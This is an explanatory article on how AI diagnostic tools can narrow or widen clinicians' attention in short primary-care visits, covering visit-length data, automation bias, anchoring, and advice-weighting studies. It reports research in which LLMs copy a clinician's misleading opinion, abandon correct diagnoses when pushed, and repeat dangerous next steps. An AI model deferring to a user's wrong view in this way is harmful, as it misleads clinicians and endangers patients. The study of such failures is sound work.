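# How AI diagnostic support can narrow clinical attention in short primary-care visits

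## Short primary-care visits and the diagnostic tools used in them

Diagnostic decision support is software that offers diagnoses, risk estimates, alerts or next steps for a particular patient while the clinician is deciding. The oldest kinds apply rules written by programmers. Newer ones learn patterns from patient records, and some use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read and write free text such as clinical notes. These tools are now used in primary care, the general practices, family doctors' offices and community clinics where most people first bring a health problem. The clinician there often has fifteen minutes or less to hear the problem, examine the patient and decide what to do. A suggestion during the visit may bring to mind a disease the clinician had not considered, but it may also fix their attention on one explanation and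 leave others unchecked.

### An ordinary visit

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 57-year-old woman books an appointment because she is tired and her bowel habits have changed.

The patient says she has been exhausted for two months and her stools are looser than before. Her doctor takes a history, asking whether she has seen blood or lost weight, what medicines she takes, how she sleeps, and whether anyone in her family has had bowel disease. He examines her, looking for the pallor that suggests anaemia and feeling her abdomen for tenderness or a lump. By now he has a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain her symptoms. It includes irritable bowel syndrome, coeliac disease (an immune reaction to gluten that damages the gut), a side effect of a new tablet, depression, and a bowel cancer that bleeds slowly enough to make her anaemic without her noticing.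 He picks a working diagnosis, the explanation he will act on for now, and makes a plan. He might order blood tests and a stool test for hidden blood, refer her to a specialist, start a treatment, or ask her to come back in two weeks.

She also wants her blood-pressure tablets renewed, and her knee hurts. He types the note as they talk.

### How long visits last and what they have to hold

The best large measurement of visit length in the United States comes from *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023), which used time stamps in the electronic records of 8.1 million adult visits to 8,091 primary-care physicians in 2017. The median physician averaged 18.9 minutes per patient. A quarter of physicians averaged 14.1 minutes or less, and another quarter averaged 24.6 minutes or more. Scheduled length was a poor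 guide to actual length, since visits booked for 30 minutes ran only four minutes longer than visits booked for 10.

*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* describes 211 visits that observers timed at the US Veterans Health Administration. In-person visits averaged 23.9 minutes, which is longer than most primary-care visits. Clinicians spent 35% of that time working in the electronic record, mostly writing notes and reading the chart, which left about fifteen and a half minutes for everything else. Some of the 23 clinicians spent over half the visit in the record.

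English visits are shorter. Stevens, Bankhead and colleagues (2017), in *Patient-level and practice-level factors associated with consultation duration*, analysed nearly a million consultations with general practitioners (GPs) between April 2013 and March 2014, and found a mean of 9.24 minutes face to face and 5.32 minutes by telephone. They measured how long each patient's record was open, which is a rough measure, since 8% of the consultations appeared to last zero minutes. The average has probably risen since. Pulse's *Patients have fewer but longer GP consultations, study finds* reports an analysis of over 500 million records in which consultations grew by about a third between 2005 and 2019, while each patient had fewer of them. Many practices still book patients at 10-minute intervals, which also have to cover record-keeping, according to *Safe working in general practice in England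 guidance* from the British doctors' union, the BMA. The BMA recommends an average of 15 minutes. Australian GPs reported an average of 18.7 minutes in the RACGP's *Patient experiences of general practice care*, but the visits were not timed.

*Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 studies of GPs worldwide and estimated visit length at 13.4 minutes. The studies varied so much that this figure does not describe any particular country, and most of them came from rich countries. A 2017 review by Irving and colleagues covered 67 countries. According to *Are primary care consultations in Trinidad patient-centered?*, its averages ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden and exceeded 15 minutes in only 16 countries. Irving and colleagues estimated that about half the world's population gets five minutes or less. In the Kenyan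 clinics where researchers have since tested AI support, the median visit took 11 minutes.

These short visits often have to cover more than one problem. Neprash and colleagues used the number of diagnoses billed to estimate the number of topics discussed, a measure they acknowledge is imperfect, and found that visits with five or more diagnoses ran 9.1 minutes longer than visits with one. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which each additional problem added about two minutes to a GP consultation. Extra problems therefore lengthen the visit, but not by much. If the woman's tablets and knee take two minutes each out of a 10-minute slot, six minutes are left for her bowel problem, including the examination and the typing. The time pressure may be getting worse, since Neprash and colleagues cite earlier research that found the content of American visits grew faster than their length.

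*Association between primary care appointment lengths and subsequent ambulatory reassessment* attributes short visits in the United States to a shortage of clinicians, growing demand, and fee-for-service payment, under which practices earn more by seeing more patients. The same paper warns that standard short slots may lead to incomplete or incorrect diagnostic evaluations. That is plausible, but direct evidence that a few more minutes improve decisions is limited. Neprash and colleagues compared each physician's longer visits with the same physician's shorter ones and found that each extra minute was associated with a 0.11 percentage point drop in the chance of an inappropriate antibiotic prescription for a cold or similar infection. Physicians prescribed such antibiotics in 55.7% of those visits, so on this estimate ten more minutes would lower the rate by about one percentage point. This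 finding is about prescribing and doesn't show whether longer visits improve diagnosis.

### How often diagnoses go wrong, and why primary care is hard

The most widely cited estimate of missed diagnosis outside hospital is for the United States. Singh and colleagues combined three large observational cohorts and put the outpatient diagnostic error rate at 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twelve million is about a twentieth of the adult population, so the rate is per adult per year, not per visit. The review also cites a later estimate by Newman-Toker and colleagues that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the United States, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm. Neither estimate is specific to primary care, and the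 first covers all outpatient care.

GPs see disease early, when it has had little time to produce symptoms, so haste and carelessness don't explain all of this. The woman's GP hears "tired" and "looser", which each fit dozens of conditions, most of them harmless. A surgeon who sees her six months later, with a scan, has a much easier question to answer.

Serious disease is also rare among primary-care patients, which affects how often the results of any test or tool are correct. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of every 1,000 patients with a particular complaint have bowel cancer, and that a tool flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. The tool will flag 18 patients with cancer and 98 without, so about five in six flags are false alarms. In a hospital clinic where half the patients have the disease, nine in ten flags from the same tool would be correct. Of the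 884 primary-care patients the tool does not flag, only two have cancer. A GP may learn from experience that most flags are wrong and that most unflagged patients do not have cancer. Both lessons are true, but relying on them can harm a patient whose flag is correct or whose cancer the tool missed.

Waiting is often the correct decision in primary care. Many symptoms clear up without treatment, and those that don't usually become easier to interpret. A doctor who asks a patient to return in two weeks is using time as a test, provided that he also does safety-netting, which means telling her what to watch for and when to come back if the diagnosis is uncertain. This makes error hard to define. If a GP does not name a cancer at the first visit but arranges the right test and a prompt review, it is not obviously a missed diagnosis. Waiting also takes up time in the visit, because the doctor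 has to explain it. Neprash and colleagues suggest that some physicians prescribe partly because discussing watchful waiting takes longer.

### The tools, by when their output arrives

For understanding effects on a clinician's attention, the most useful way to sort diagnostic products is by when they make suggestions, because the clinician has no diagnoses in mind before taking the history but has formed an opinion by the end of the visit.

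Clinicians see the output of some tools before they see the patient. *AI and the Future Primary Care Workforce*, a June 2025 brief from the California Health Care Foundation, lists software that sorts patients' messages by urgency and software that summarises the chart to support diagnosis. In the woman's case, an online booking form might ask her a few questions and label the request "digestive upset, routine", which the doctor would read before meeting her.

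Other tools run only on request. The doctor types a few lines about the case into an LLM or a purpose-built product and asks what could explain it. He chooses when to ask and how to word the question, and he gets back a ranked list of possible diagnoses, usually with reasons.

In a third arrangement, the software runs in the background, reading the record while the doctor types and showing an alert when something in it matches a condition. The logic can be very simple. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, give the example of a rule that orders a chest X-ray if the patient has a temperature of at least 38.5°C and coughs up green sputum. Anyone can read such a rule and see why the alert appeared. Systems that learn from data generally perform better, but they may rely on features that no doctor could put into words. AI scribes, which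 draft the clinical note from the conversation, also work in the background. They are not in themselves decision support, but a diagnostic tool may read the notes they draft.

A risk score uses a patient's record to estimate the chance that they have a particular disease. For example, it might estimate a 2% chance that a woman has an undetected bowel cancer, based on her age and blood counts. The score may appear before, during or after the visit. Unlike a list of diagnoses, it covers only one disease, and the doctor has to decide what level of risk is worth a referral.

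How many clinicians use any of this depends heavily on the question. The broadest recent comparison is the Commonwealth Fund's survey of primary-care doctors in ten countries, carried out between March and September 2025. Dorn (2026), in *Ärztinnen und Ärzte in der Grundversorgung*, a report for the Swiss Health Observatory, gives the share who said that their practice used AI for anything at all:

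| Country | Practice uses AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | 50.7% |
| Canada | 42.8% |
| Netherlands | 41.8% |
| United States | 37.5% |
| Australia | 29.7% |
| Sweden | 28.9% |
| United Kingdom | 28.8% |
| France | 18.6% |
| Switzerland | 16.2% |
| Germany | 15.7% |

Much of the AI use in primary care is for paperwork. The CHCF brief lists scribes and documentation software as the most widely adopted generative tools in primary care, but it also says that older predictive tools, such as risk models and decision algorithms, are already in extensive use. The Swiss survey reports diagnostic use separately, with 12.5% of doctors using AI to support diagnosis in at least half of cases and 48% in at least a quarter. These percentages apparently cover only doctors whose practices have AI.

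American surveys show a similar pattern. Waldren (2025), in *Survey*, reports that half of 1,267 primary-care clinicians had used AI for at least one task at work. They answered in the autumn of 2024, so the share is very likely higher now. TechTarget, apparently breaking down the same survey, reports that 23% used AI-enabled clinical decision support and 32% used AI for clerical support. Yet Rock Health's *AI Is in the Doctor's Bag*, based on the company's survey with the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that 83% of respondents used some kind of clinical decision support at least weekly. Clinicians therefore did not think of most of the decision support they used as AI.

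*Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* (Fox 7 Austin, 2025) describes a wider survey of 2,206 doctors and nurses in 109 countries by the publisher Elsevier. Fewer than one in five used AI for clinical decisions, and most of those who used AI at all relied on general products such as ChatGPT. Evaluations of specialised diagnostic products may therefore be of little use for understanding how doctors use a general chatbot between patients.

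### Automation bias, anchoring and premature closure

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A doctor shows this bias by accepting a tool's output without checking it against the patient. The term comes from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated cockpit aids in the 1990s. Researchers on medical software later adopted the idea. Holm and colleagues, who are legal scholars, quote a definition from that medical literature, in which users accept the computer's output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

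It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice from the tool. Suppose the woman has cancer, but her doctor asks an LLM for a diagnosis, sees irritable bowel syndrome at the top, prescribes something for cramps and drops the stool test he had been about to order. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the practice's software alerts doctors to falling blood counts but can't read her last result, which a hospital laboratory sent as a scanned letter. No alert appears, and the doctor, who used to look through old results himself, doesn't open the letter. Omission errors are harder to study because there is no wrong suggestion to point to. They are also easy to make because serious disease is rare, so a tool that flags nothing is usually right. In the invented example above, it was right 882 of the 884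 times it flagged nothing.

Anchoring is giving too much weight to an early piece of information, so that later judgements stay close to it. Suppose a booking form says "digestive upset, routine", and the doctor starts by putting the chance of cancer at about 1%. When the patient mentions that she has lost six kilos, he raises it to 2%. A colleague who heard about the weight loss before seeing the form might have said 10%, despite having the same facts. A referral letter, a previous diagnosis or the patient's own theory can anchor a doctor just as well as software can.

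Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before checking reasonable alternatives. For example, a doctor might decide four minutes into a visit that the patient has irritable bowel syndrome and never ask about bleeding. Anchoring is different because it distorts how strongly the doctor believes a diagnosis without necessarily ending the search. An anchored doctor can keep looking, and a blood test may still correct the mistake. A doctor can also stop early without being anchored, because the waiting room is full.

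Studies often blur anchoring, premature closure and commission errors, partly because one event can contain several. A doctor who reads the LLM's answer first, gives it too much weight, asks nothing more and treats the wrong disease has made all three errors. If an experiment records only the final diagnosis, researchers cannot tell which error occurred, and the remedies differ. To show anchoring, researchers have to vary the order in which doctors see the information, or have doctors write down an estimate both before and after the advice. To show premature closure, they have to record the questions and tests that the doctor skipped. To show that automation itself matters, they have to give some doctors advice from a machine and others the same advice from a human colleague. If both groups follow it equally, the problem is deference to advice in general.

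Following wrong advice need not be a sign of bias. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in an emergency department treating a patient with chest pain. Her department's guideline tells her to consult an AI system, and she has good reason to believe it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of condition A, 13% of B, and 11% for everything else together. She treats A, but the patient has one of the rare conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. If the system's percentages are accurate, about one patient in four with that result has something other than A, so a doctor who always treats A will regularly make commission errors and may still do better than she would alone. The better criticism is that she might have checked for the condition that made the treatment dangerous. Holm and colleagues think such over-reliance is predictable and more likely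 under high workload and time pressure, and they conclude that it would usually be unfair to call her negligent.

### How a tool can widen the search

It is at least as easy to imagine these tools widening a doctor's attention as narrowing it, and that is why people build them. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four items, which limits how many competing diagnoses a doctor can weigh at once. Software does not have this limit. The CHCF brief reports an expectation that AI will identify rare conditions better than a busy clinician. Because a small number of diseases account for so much serious harm, a system that prompted doctors to suspect those diseases at the right moment could in principle prevent many missed diagnoses.

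Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at removing bias has had inconsistent results. This strengthens the case for tools that list possible diagnoses. A doctor who has not thought about coeliac disease since medical school will not find it by thinking harder, but he might find it on a list. In the woman's visit, an LLM that named coeliac disease and bowel cancer alongside irritable bowel syndrome could prompt the doctor to order one blood test and one stool test, which he could do in under a minute.

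Whether the list has that effect depends on how he uses it. Sánchez describes two patterns of reliance, as a framework rather than as observed types of doctor. In one, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In the other, the clinician anchors on the output and defers to it in any disagreement. The first pattern takes time, because the doctor would have to ask about or rule out each of the ten possible diagnoses, and he has six minutes for the woman's bowel symptoms. The list widens his search if he reads all of it and orders the two tests, but narrows it if he reads only the top line.

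## How the clinician's notes shape what the tool suggests

A diagnostic tool can use only what someone has asked, observed and recorded. It can't take into account that the woman with bowel trouble looks pale, or that she paused before answering a question, unless the doctor writes it down. An AI scribe records more of the conversation than most doctors would type, but it can't record answers to questions nobody asked.

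The doctor's early hunch guides what he asks. Suppose that within a minute of meeting the woman he suspects irritable bowel syndrome (IBS). He asks about bloating, cramps and stress, which all fit that diagnosis, and she says yes to each. He still has to discuss her knee and her tablets, so he doesn't ask about blood in her stools or weight loss. He types "57, tired 2 months, loose stools, bloating, cramps, stress at work, ?IBS", where "?" means "possible", and gives the note to an LLM. The model ranks IBS first and lists the bloating, cramps and stress as supporting evidence.

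The doctor's hunch shaped the tool's answer in two ways. It determined which facts he put in the note, and he also wrote the hunch itself at the end, so it was part of the model's input. The answer therefore isn't independent of his own view, though it looks to him like a second opinion from a colleague.

### Why the tool's agreement can be weak evidence

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients have notes identical to hers, and 50 of them have bowel cancer. The doctor settles on irritable bowel syndrome each time. The LLM reads the same words each time, and we assume for simplicity that it always gives the same answer. If it agrees with him about one patient, it agrees about all 1,000, including the 50 with cancer. A patient's chance of cancer is therefore still 5% after the tool agrees.

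Now suppose a colleague sees the same patients, takes her own history and asks about weight. Of the 50 patients with cancer, 30 have lost weight, and so have 50 of the other 950. She objects to the diagnosis whenever she hears about weight loss. Of the 80 patients for whom she objects, 30 have cancer, so her objection raises the chance of cancer from 5% to 37.5%. She agrees with the doctor about the other 920, of whom 20 have cancer, so her agreement lowers the chance to 2.2%.

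The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds of cancer after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the patient has cancer ÷ chance of agreement if she does not)

For the colleague, the fraction in brackets is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, so her agreement cuts the odds by more than half. For the LLM, the fraction is 1 ÷ 1, so its agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

Real cases are less extreme. An LLM's answers vary from one run to the next, and a good model might list bowel cancer simply because a 57-year-old's bowel habits have changed. The model can also supply medical knowledge that the doctor may lack, even when it has no independent information about the patient. If it suggests the same diagnosis he did, that gives him some protection against having forgotten a disease, but very little against having missed a symptom. If it suggests a different one even when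 given only the facts he selected, he has a good reason to look again.

There is some evidence that clinicians go to LLMs for agreement. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. When they could use an LLM as they liked, the clinicians mostly looked things up or checked what they already thought. They gave it plenty of detail about the case, but skimmed the answer for one point that confirmed their view and moved on. The sample is too small to show how common this is. A confirming point adds little information if it came from the doctor's own note, whatever effect it has on the doctor's estimate.

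### When the note contains the doctor's opinion

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a doctor's stated opinion by changing the opinion and keeping the facts of each case the same. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model generated before it answered. For each case, every configuration produced 20 lists of diagnoses and next steps under each of three conditions.

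In the first condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert opinion, which a medical student compiled from the journal's published discussion and an experienced clinician checked. The opinion listed possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and appropriate next steps. In the third, the team made the opinion misleading by deleting the correct diagnosis and replacing the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose. The team always instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

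The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average with the expert opinion, and all 21 configurations improved. With the misleading opinion, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with reasoning off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

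The expert list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate copying from better reasoning. The misleading list was also a fairly mild error, because it left out the right disease without arguing for a particular wrong one. The results therefore don't show that good opinions help four times as much as bad ones harm.

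Copying was common. A model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs without the expert opinion and 93.5% with it. When the team repeated this test on GPT-4o with lists that real clinicians had written in an earlier study, the figures were 8.3% and 79.4%. A doctor may not recognise his own ideas when they come back in a list presented as independent analysis, though he can usually tell when a chatbot is openly agreeing with him.

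The models also repeated bad next steps. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading steps by how badly they could hurt a patient. Averaged over the 21 configurations, the models repeated this share of them:

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

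A doctor normally asks once, so the "at least one" column overstates the risk in a single consultation. A model that repeats a doctor's dangerous plan in one run out of ten is still an unreliable check on the doctor's mistakes.

In a further experiment, the team let the model choose a diagnosis and then had a simulated clinician argue for a different one. GPT-4o switched in 97% of runs when its choice was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, and in every run when its choice was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis in only 5.6% to 7.3% of runs, but it also switched to the right one only about a quarter of the time when the clinician argued for it. Choosing a model that is less easily misled may therefore make its mistakes harder for clinicians to correct.

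Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested how seven models, most of them small, respond to an opinion that names a specific wrong disease. They used 1,035 cases drawn largely from medical exams and question banks. After each model had given a diagnosis, the researchers told it that other people favoured a particular wrong one and asked it to reconsider. Final accuracy was between 4.6 and 38.2 points lower when those people were experienced clinicians than when they were neighbours with no medical training. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the team ran a control on GPT-5-mini in which only the source changed. The gap remained, with accuracy of 64.9% after the clinicians' opinion and 71.8% after the neighbours'. Clinicians' opinions generally misled the four models with extra medical training more than the other three.

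In a related test, GPT-5-mini was right in 59.4% of cases when the clinicians' opinion named only the wrong disease, and in 82.9% when it named both the wrong and the right disease. This suggests that a doctor who writes "?IBS ?cancer" will get a more useful answer than one who writes "?IBS". However, one of the two diseases named in the experiment was always correct, which may not be true of a doctor's notes.

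It is sensible for a model to give a clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, because clinicians are usually right more often, and doing so may well make the model more accurate overall. But the more the model's answer depends on the clinician's opinion, the less the clinician can learn from its agreement.

Lopez and colleagues found that, in all three models they tried, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in his reasoning restored the correct diagnoses lost to the misleading opinion. For models that are easily swayed by the clinician's opinion, they also recommend asking for the model's list before sharing one's own. Both precautions are easy to take, but they address only the "?IBS" at the end of the note and don't make up for the doctor not asking about weight loss. The models in both studies were given the clinical findings they needed, so the results do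 not measure what happens when a hunch keeps an important finding out of the note.

### How models perform on early, incomplete cases

Missing facts lower a model's accuracy, as they would a doctor's. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested one model, Qwen3-30B, on medical questions without letting it request more information. It scored between 0.58 and 0.69 with limited information about the patient and between 0.86 and 0.91 with full information. Such a drop is more dangerous if the model shows no less confidence, and *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that LLMs stayed highly confident when the evidence was ambiguous and often chose an answer when they should have declined.

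Primary-care visits begin with little information and many possible explanations, and models seem to do worst at this point. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, took 21 LLMs through 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models were:

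- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Opus
- **Google:** Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.0 Pro
- **DeepSeek:** V3 and R1
- **xAI:** Grok 3 and Grok 4

Questions could have more than one correct answer, and a model failed a question unless it selected every correct option and no incorrect ones. By this measure, failure rates on differential-diagnosis questions often exceeded 80%, and did so for every model according to a commentary on the website Peter Attia MD. Accuracy on these questions is given as about 75% in the same commentary, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Failure rates were lowest for the final diagnosis. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information, according to Mass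 General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study.

The 80% failure rate includes lists that were mostly right. A list with five of six reasonable diagnoses failed, and so did a complete list with one wrong addition, so the rate does not measure how often the models missed the patient's disease. A doctor could find either list useful, unless the missing diagnosis was a serious one such as cancer. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but their failure rate does not distinguish lists that were too short from lists that were too long. They also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores, and did not give doctors the same questions for comparison. The study does show that a model's accuracy on a finished case is a poor guide to its usefulness at the start of one.

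Newer models have not clearly solved this problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and three older models on 861 health questions. Some were vague questions with no signs of urgency, which physicians had judged to need more context for a good answer. The models answered 73% to 96% of these inappropriately, compared with 5% to 36% of vague questions that contained signs of urgency. Someone who reports being "tired" with "looser" stools has given little context and no alarming detail, so her case resembles the questions the models handled worst.

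These rates call for some caution because other LLMs scored the answers, and Handler and colleagues use "premature closure" more broadly than doctors do. In one example, a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending a check-up. They count this as a failure because they think the model should have recommended the check-up first. That is a reasonable standard for a chatbot advising a patient, but a doctor who asked what could cause a tremor would want the list.

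### Models that stop asking, or stay with their first diagnosis

A model could break the loop between hunch and note by asking the doctor for missing information. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for enough. They wrote 20 complex blood cancer cases and gave them to 32 LLMs. Each case had three rounds, from a first outpatient visit to detailed laboratory work. In each round, the model could request information one item at a time and decided when to stop and commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

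The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round but only 1.8 in the third, when they obtained about a quarter of the available results. Models that gathered more of the available information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may be better at both, so this doesn't prove that asking more questions made them more accurate.

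Other work points more directly to models stopping too soon. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined cases in which a model had committed to a wrong diagnosis before it had enough evidence. When the researchers supplied the missing evidence, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on which model was tested. So in many of these cases the model could recognise the disease but had stopped before it reached the decisive finding. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, also reports that LLMs often diagnose complete cases well but struggle when they have to gather the evidence themselves.

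The evidence that models anchor on a first diagnosis is weaker. Braitsch and colleagues found that when a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, its final diagnosis was also not fully correct 65.6% of the time. But the final round required a precise molecular subtype, and naming the right cancer without it earned only partial credit. About half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round also lost full marks by the end, mostly for this reason. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Another LLM checked the written reasoning of 17 models for anchoring, early stopping and similar mistakes, and found errors in fewer than 9% of evaluations.

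Relapsed leukaemia is very different from loose stools in a 10-minute appointment, so these scores are a poor guide to how a model would do in general practice. The tendency to stop early matters more there than the scores do. A doctor who pastes in a one-line note usually gets a list of diagnoses straight away. If the doctor hasn't thought to ask about weight loss and the model doesn't ask either, the patient may never be asked.

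### Diagnoses that patients bring from chatbots

The loop can also begin before the visit. If a chatbot has told the woman that she has irritable bowel syndrome, she may describe only the symptoms that fit, and the doctor may then write her version into the note. Asaithambi (2026), in *When the AI diagnosis arrives before the patient does*, argues that such patients arrive defending a conclusion, and that 15-minute visits leave too little time to reopen the question. This is one neurologist's opinion, based on his experience with a hospital patient who, he concedes, may have been right. He also cites an unnamed survey in which half of physicians said that patients at least occasionally mention using AI tools before a visit, but this does not show whether the chatbot's answer changes the diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues cite research in which an LLM identified medical conditions well on its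 own but did not help lay people identify them better. The experiment by Fang and colleagues indirectly measures how a lay opinion affects a second AI tool. A wrong diagnosis from untrained neighbours made a correct answer wrong in 1.2% to 5.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.3% to 37.3% when the same diagnosis came from clinicians. A chatbot's mistake may therefore do more damage once the doctor has adopted it and entered it as his own impression.

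## How a suggestion shifts the clinician's own estimate

A doctor's notes shape the tool's answer, and the answer may then change the doctor's mind. Suppose the GP treating the woman with bowel trouble thinks that 2% of patients like her have bowel cancer, and a risk calculator then puts the figure at 8%. He can keep his own estimate, adopt the calculator's, or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists describe his choice with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

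weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A GP who stays at 2% gives the advice a weight of 0, and one who moves all the way to 8% gives it a weight of 1. In an experiment with 157 British GPs and a cancer calculator, the average weight was 0.54. In the woman's case, a GP who gave the advice that weight would move 3.24 of the 6 points and finish at about 5.2%.

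The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice. If the GP had started at 8%, the bottom of the fraction would be zero. Researchers have to leave such cases out, so they miss any confidence a doctor gains when the calculator's figure matches their own. The formula can also give values outside the range from 0 to 1. A GP who drops to 1% after seeing the 8% has a weight of −0.17, and one who rises to 14% has a weight of 2. Researchers often reset such values to 0 or 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with and without time limits, warn that this may hide how strongly people reacted. They use an alternative measure, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish overshooting the advice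 from stopping short of it, so a GP who ends at 6% and one who ends at 14% both score 0.67.

### What GPs did with a cancer risk calculator

The figure of 0.54 comes from Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. This was a vignette study, in which clinicians judge written or simulated cases instead of real patients. GPs with an average of 14 years' experience each judged 20 patients with symptoms that could point to bowel cancer, in two online sessions at least a day apart. The advice came from QCancer, a calculator built into British GPs' record software that estimates the chance of cancer from a patient's demographics, risk factors and symptoms. Its estimates for the 20 patients ranged from 0.58% to 57.23%, and half were below about 4.2%.

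For each patient, the GP first wrote down how many of 100 such patients were likely to have bowel cancer, gave a range that almost certainly contained the answer, and rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. The next screen showed the case again with QCancer's figure and the GP's three answers, which the GP could then revise. GPs who wanted to keep their answers had to retype them, so keeping them saved no effort.

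On average, the GPs started 16.5 percentage points away from QCancer's estimate, moved 10.2 points towards it and finished 6.4 points away. Few individual responses were close to this average, though. GPs did not move at all in 29% of responses and adopted QCancer's figure completely in 27%, while they moved about halfway (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6) in only 12%. If they treated the woman's case in the same way, more of them would finish at 2% or 8% than near 5.2%. Some of this split may arise because the GPs had to answer in whole numbers, so a GP at 7% who saw advice of 8% could only ignore or adopt it.

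An average of 0.54 is high compared with the earlier research that Pálfi and colleagues review. In the first study to use the measure, volunteers estimated numbers of infected cattle, then saw advice presented as coming from other people, and mostly gave it a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. In a later series of forecasting and perception tasks with advice from an algorithm, weights ran from 0.35 to 0.45, although national-security professionals in the same research gave the algorithm only 0.15 to 0.30. Most of these experiments used students and questions of little importance. The GPs gave advice more weight than the students did, although experts could reasonably have given it less.

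Pálfi and colleagues found that GPs gave QCancer's advice somewhat less weight when it was far from their own view, but did not reject it. The further QCancer was from a GP's first estimate, the further the GP moved. On the study's fitted curve, one more point of disagreement added about 0.78 points of movement when the two figures were close, and about 0.62 points when they were 40 points apart. Psychologists had expected people to dismiss such distant advice. In an earlier study, 15 GPs used QCancer in consultations with actors, and the experienced ones claimed to ignore it when it contradicted them.

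About half of the GPs read a description of QCancer before they started. They learned that it came from a study of 2.5 million patients and distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time. These GPs shifted their estimates only 0.4 points further than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Pálfi and colleagues treat this as evidence that the description had no effect. But their statistical test only just reached the usual threshold for that conclusion, and a simpler analysis that left out distance gave a difference of 1.4 points, so a small effect is still possible. Most of the GPs already had a good opinion of cancer calculators, so the description may have had little room to increase their trust.

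Seeing QCancer's figure also made the GPs more certain. The average width of their ranges fell from 18.5 to 16.0 points, and they narrowed the range in 41% of responses and widened it in 17%. They narrowed it more when QCancer was close to their own estimate, an effect of agreement that the weight of advice can't measure. Their extra confidence was reasonable because QCancer draws on the records of a very large number of patients. A doctor has much less reason to become more certain when an LLM repeats his own "?IBS".

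### When following the advice is rational

Rosbach and colleagues describe the GPs' average of 0.54 as "a moderate anchoring effect". Pálfi and colleagues think the GPs moved too little. The average isn't enough to settle this disagreement, because the weight a doctor should give advice depends on how accurate it is compared with the doctor's own estimate.

Suppose that neither the doctor nor the tool tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The weight that gives the most accurate final estimate on average is then:

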